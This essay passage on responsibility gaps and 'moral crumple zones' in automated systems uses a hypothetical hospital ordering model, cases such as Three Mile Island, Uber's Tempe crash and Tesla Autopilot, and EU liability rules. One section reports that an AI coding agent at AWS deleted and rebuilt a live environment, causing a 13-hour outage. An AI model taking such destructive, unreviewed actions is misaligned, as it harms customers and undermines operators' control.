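The Cambridge chapter uses the example of a driver with epilepsy to test whether responsibility requires control. She knows she might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car at that moment, yet she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing it might kill civilians. It accepts that a gap in responsibility remains if nobody could or should have foreseen that kind of harm.

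This is a good answer to Matthias's point about statistics. The hospital places 100 medicine orders a week, or 5,200 a year, so it should expect about five to fall short. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is well under 1%. Whoever bought the model therefore had good reason to expect that some medicine would run short, even though nobody could have known that it would be the antibiotic that Saturday.

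But knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong. If the staff who used to order medicines by hand ordered too little 20 times a year, choosing a model that does so five times a year was a good decision, and it would be strange to blame the director for it. Danaher (2022) similarly argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless even if what follows is not.

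Danaher also describes an opposing argument from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If a hospital's management team lets a machine divide the budget between treatments and something goes wrong, Di Nucci thinks the team is just as responsible as if it had divided the money itself. The two views can be reconciled, because the team has to answer for the result of the method it chose but deserves blame only if that method was a bad choice.

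A person who didn't know something can also be responsible if their role required them to know it. A driver who runs a red light can't plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it, and a director who never read the model's error rate is in much the same position. But this argument doesn't extend beyond a person's duties, and the manager made the two checks that were her duty.

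### Whether a gap is a loss

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap when responsibility traces back to a person. If it doesn't, and it isn't appropriate to blame machines either, there is still no gap, because the demand to blame someone was misplaced.

Matthias might accept most of this. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, and Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The disagreement is about whether it matters if such cases become common. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to a much older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

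I think Tigard is right that the family has no claim to a culprit if there isn't one. But it can still ask for an explanation, for compensation and for changes that protect the next patient, since none of these requires a culprit. The hospital should also find out why a rule against surplus stock applied to antibiotics before it concludes that nobody is to blame.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients need the last dose of a drug, whoever chooses between them will fail one and may feel guilty for years. People sometimes cope by delegating such decisions, but that only moves the burden to somebody else. A machine can decide without suffering, but delegating to it relieves people only if nobody then traces the choice back to them.

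Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, where serious moral claims conflict and nobody can satisfy them all. The argument also requires that the machine be reliable and that people not delegate so often that they lose the habit of moral judgement. Drawing lots would spare people the burden too, but it ignores differences between the claims, which matter in decisions such as dividing funding between hospitals.

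The obvious risk is that organisations will blame automated systems to avoid responsibility. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did this when advertisers used its automatically generated categories to target antisemites. Facebook pointed to the complexity of a system that it controlled and profited from. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes asking openly, before delegating a choice, whether it really is tragic.

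The antibiotic case fails that test because no serious moral claim weighed against exempting medicines from the rule. Deciding how much to spend on emergency reserves comes closer to passing, since the same money could pay for other patients' treatment.

### Four gaps and one named approver

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that learning machines are only one of the causes. A large bureaucracy can produce gaps without any AI. Hospitals often respond to worries about responsibility by putting a person's name on each decision, which only partly addresses each of the four gaps.

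| Gap | What is missing | How AI can contribute | What a named approver changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Harm is harder to predict and prevent, so people have good excuses | Closes the gap only if she could have recognised the error and stopped it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque system | She can explain her own reasons, if she had any beyond the model's |
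| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and private contractors | The forum has someone to question, but not the people who built the system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers and managers consider only the technical benefits | She may take more care, while others take less because they rely on her |

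In the antibiotic case, naming the manager as responsible does not narrow the culpability gap, because she approved the order that would have prevented the harm. She can explain both of her approvals, but not why the model's first order was too small or why the rule covered medicines.

Loi and Spielkamp describe an employee in a public personnel department who rates job applicants with a program unsuitable for the post. She was poorly trained and has little time, and her managers encourage everyone to use the program. If a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the program seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. That isn't a satisfactory answer, because she doesn't know the program's limits. Loi and Spielkamp say that blaming or punishing her wouldn't achieve accountability. Her boss, who could say why she was poorly trained, owes the applicant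 no explanation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are equally doubtful about remedies that address only one gap. Software that explains the model's forecast would help the family understand Tuesday's order but not Thursday's refusal. A scheme that compensates patients without proof of fault would pay for the harm, which matters a great deal, but a rich company might just pay and carry on as before. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, so the family can't count on new EU rules either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement for meaningful human control.

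### The problem of many hands

In modern government, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Unlike Matthias's gap, this problem can arise when many people are at fault. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else hadn't checked them, and the ship's design made it unstable. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each bore.

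Thompson asks whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly. People can then offer excuses, for example that they didn't know or had no choice, and others can judge whether those excuses are valid. Thompson rejects the common shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the organisation as a whole.

In the antibiotic case, the excuses vary a lot in quality:

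- The manager approved Tuesday's order, but she had no reason to think it was too small.
- The developer disclosed the error rate and had never heard of the seven-day rule.
- The finance department knew that its rule would refuse second orders. It didn't know that this could leave a patient without medicine, but it could have found out by asking the pharmacy.
- The director approved both the model and the rule, and received the error rate with the contract.

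The statement that every part did its job is ambiguous. The software applied the rule as written, but that doesn't show that the people who wrote the rule did their job well.

### Responsibility for the whole design

Neither the model nor the rule was especially dangerous alone. Before the rule, a second order would have covered each of the five or so shortages a year, because medicines arrive the day after the hospital orders them. With the rule, these shortages have no quick remedy. Anyone who knew both the error rate and the rule could have worked this out in a few minutes.

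In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson returned to the problem of many hands, asking how to design responsibility in complex organisations. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that when designers divide work between people and machines, they should mark the *decision points*, where someone or something chooses an action, and the *responsibility points*, where the consequences of that choice have to be identified. Finance made a decision when it added the rule, but the hospital had no point at which anyone had to consider how the rule would affect medicines.

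Whether responsibility for the design settles the family's question depends on how the design came about.

If the director had a duty to review how the parts worked together and never did, it is fair to blame her, even though she took no part in that week's orders. The harm was foreseeable, and she could have prevented it by exempting medicines.

If instead nobody had this duty, the failure lies with whoever should have assigned it, perhaps the hospital's board. This is harder to establish, because several people may also have shaped how the organisation divides its work. The board may have inherited the division from its predecessors, and the supplier may have recommended it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that those involved take on responsibility together. This could help if each of them accepts a specific duty, but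 with only a general promise to share responsibility, the finance department and the pharmacy could each assume that the other had checked the rule.

Now suppose the hospital did everything well. The director reviewed the whole arrangement, exempted medicines from the rule and paid for a reserve, which cut expected shortages to one in ten years. She published that figure, and then the one shortage happened. In this case, I think Matthias is right that blaming anybody would be unfair, and Tigard is right that no one has escaped blame they deserved.

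Somebody still had to decide that one shortage in ten years was acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the view of the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the harm if the risk was as low as technology allows and no individual bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this may let experts set the standard they are judged by. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence, partly because a profession's opinion may reflect its own interests. By the same reasoning, the hospital shouldn't decide how many shortages are acceptable without hearing from patients.

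Even in this best case, the director owes the family an explanation before a forum that can question her figures, and the hospital should compensate the patient. Making her responsible for the whole design therefore ensures that someone has to answer, even when no one is to blame. This is fair only if she has the power to change the parts as well as a duty to review them. That duty has to continue after the system is running, because finance added its rule later. The hospital could require her agreement before anyone changes a rule that affects medicines.

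## People blamed for what they could not control

If the family of the patient who went without the antibiotic asks for the records, they will find the manager's name, because she approved both orders. The director who accepted the model and the seven-day rule doesn't appear in that week's paperwork. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in the manager's position often take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

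Misplaced blame differs from Matthias's responsibility gap in that people do blame somebody, but they choose the wrong person or blame the right person too much. The gap can lead to misplaced blame, because people who want a culprit and can't find a deserving one may blame whoever was nearest. Such blame is more likely when a person's responsibility didn't match their authority before anything went wrong.

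### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left valves on the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

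Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had to infer the water level from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. The plant's managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems but also concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

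Elish sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall. A junior pilot raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, set the warning off again. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but hadn't yet replaced those on this aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, while American news coverage focused on the pilots.

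The rules for certifying autopilots help explain why operators get blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't make sense of the situation in that time, only the pilot is officially at fault. For this reason, Elish considers a moral crumple zone to be more than a scapegoat. The operator can be blamed without anyone planning it if the official definition of a fault rules out every other cause.

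Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' screens had indicated that the machine had delivered no dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

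That is a plausible guess from three cases Elish chose as illustrations, and it concerns public opinion, mainly in the United States, more than legal liability. Opinion can still affect legal outcomes, since people who believe they are at fault may never claim what they are owed. The label is also easy to overuse. It doesn't fit an operator who had the facts, time and power to prevent a harm but didn't, because that operator is partly to blame.

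### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, the agent's solution was to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, which led to a 13-hour outage. The agent had the same permissions as an operator, and no second person had to review what it did. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

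Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. Somebody had set up a role (a set of permissions) too broadly, which Amazon said could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

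The two sides do contradict each other about a second incident. The newspaper reported at least two outages, and Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". About the December outage, they mostly emphasise different links in one chain:

| Link in the chain | Who emphasises it | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the environment | The *Financial Times* | A smaller repair, or a request for permission |
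| The role allowed the deletion | Amazon | A narrower role |
| The engineers let the agent work without intervening | The newspaper's source | An engineer who read the plan first |
| No second person had to approve the change | The *Financial Times* | Mandatory review, which Amazon added afterwards |

Amazon is right that an agent can delete only what its role permits. But the role doesn't explain why the agent used that permission on a working system. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less destructive repair.

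"User error" is also vague about who the user was. The engineer who started the agent may not have set up the role, and couldn't have made peer review compulsory across the company. Amazon's management could have required it, and was also pressing staff to use AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a goal of 80% weekly use. Amazon didn't name the engineer, so this is at most a mild case of a moral crumple zone. Blaming the AI would be no better, because it would excuse everyone who decided what the agent was allowed to do.

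### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car's built-in Volvo automatic braking system would probably have stopped it in time, but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible.

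The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the state's insufficient oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

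Criminal law cannot divide a verdict along such a chain. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

In *Moral crumple zones*, Naughton counts the driver as an example of Elish's idea. This is only partly convincing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge says even motivated people stop watching well. She had more control than she used. But Uber had decided to rely on one person's attention with the car's own braking switched off, and she was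 the only person a court convicted.

### A third of the blame for Tesla

A civil jury can divide blame by percentage. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a man driving a Tesla with Autopilot on bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

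In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% (Claims Journal, 2026). It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The driver's share of the blame didn't reduce these damages because they are meant to punish and deter.

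Tesla's own advertising made its defence awkward. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video, mentioned in a pre-trial ruling, which told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That description closely matches the idea of a moral crumple zone. The footage later turned out to be staged.

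The verdict isn't final. The trial judge refused to set it aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page describes a July brief in which business groups led by the Chamber asked the appeal court to vacate the verdict. They argued that it would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

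Percentages let a jury divide blame between the driver and the company. But the jury had no formula for reaching 33%, and nobody can check whether 25% or 50% would have been more accurate.

### A chatbot's advice about a fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot answered a customer directly, with no employee involved. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and Air Canada refused the refund.

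Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate*).

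Air Canada blamed software, which can't pay, and also blamed the customer. Either argument would have left him with the loss. The tribunal rejected both arguments, but its ruling carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless. From 9 December 2026, people in the EU won't need to show this for certain kinds of harm from defective software, including AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects regardless of fault. The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before that date. Each country has to pass its own law to apply the directive, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government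 had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

One provision bears directly on moral crumple zones, because it keeps a manufacturer's liability to the victim the same when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage. If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million for their losses. It could then have tried to recover part of that from the driver under national law. If a defect in the hospital's model injured a patient, the manager's approval of the order wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the patient.

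This protects victims from an argument over shares of responsibility, but it doesn't stop newspapers from blaming the manager or the hospital from disciplining her. It also protects operators less when they are the ones hurt, because a court may reduce their compensation if they were at fault.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money.

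Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer may then rebut the presumption. In the antibiotic case, the model made no more errors than its developer had disclosed, so the family might not be able to show a defect.

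In a debate in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the withdrawn AI liability rules to be brought back, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Measuring a person's influence

Courts and juries divide blame by judgement. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate one part of it, a person's causal influence on what a system does. Where the person makes the final choice, their measure is

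responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the information from the machine. H(X) is the *entropy* of X, a measure of how uncertain the action is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 0 if the action is certain and 1 if two actions are equally likely. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the person's action that the machine's information doesn't account for.

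Suppose the hospital's model marks half of all orders "approve" and half "refuse", and three reviewers each approve half of them:

| Reviewer | Uncertainty before we see the model's mark | Uncertainty after we see it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows it nine times in ten, whichever mark it gives | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

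As the last row shows, a reviewer who disagrees with the model one time in ten still leaves almost half the uncertainty, because we can't predict which orders will be the exceptions. The score therefore isn't simply the share of cases in which the person disagrees.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a hypothetical weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, while a person makes the final decision. They assume that the person is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's responsibility falls below 20%. If both are equally good and fairly accurate, it is between 40% and 60%. The results are the same whether the person must authorise each attack or can only stop it, partly because the model ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a person "in the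 loop" can expose that person to blame without giving them much influence.

The score does not measure whether the influence improved the decisions. A reviewer who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores 1. A careful reviewer who checks every order and always reaches the same answer as the model scores 0, the same as one who follows the model without checking. If a manager approves every order, both entropies are 0 and the score is undefined.

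A low score is therefore a poor excuse by itself, since people can lower their own influence by not paying attention, as the driver in Tempe did. Comparing a reviewer's score with the score a perfectly rational reviewer would get in the same job would be more useful. If even the rational reviewer would score close to 0, the job allows almost no influence, and blaming the actual reviewer for the outcome is probably unfair. If the rational reviewer would score 0.5 and the actual one scores 0.05, she may have left much of her control unused.

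The measure also divides influence only between the person and the machine. It counts the influence of the developers, the managers who chose the machine and whoever set its permissions as part of Y. Because it averages over many cases, it can't be used to determine who caused a particular accident.

Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events that gives each party a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made the difference. If narrowing the role, choosing a gentler repair and requiring a second reviewer would each have prevented Amazon's outage, then N is 0 for all three and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. A court dividing the cost would still need to ask who had a duty to prevent the deletion and who could most easily have done so.
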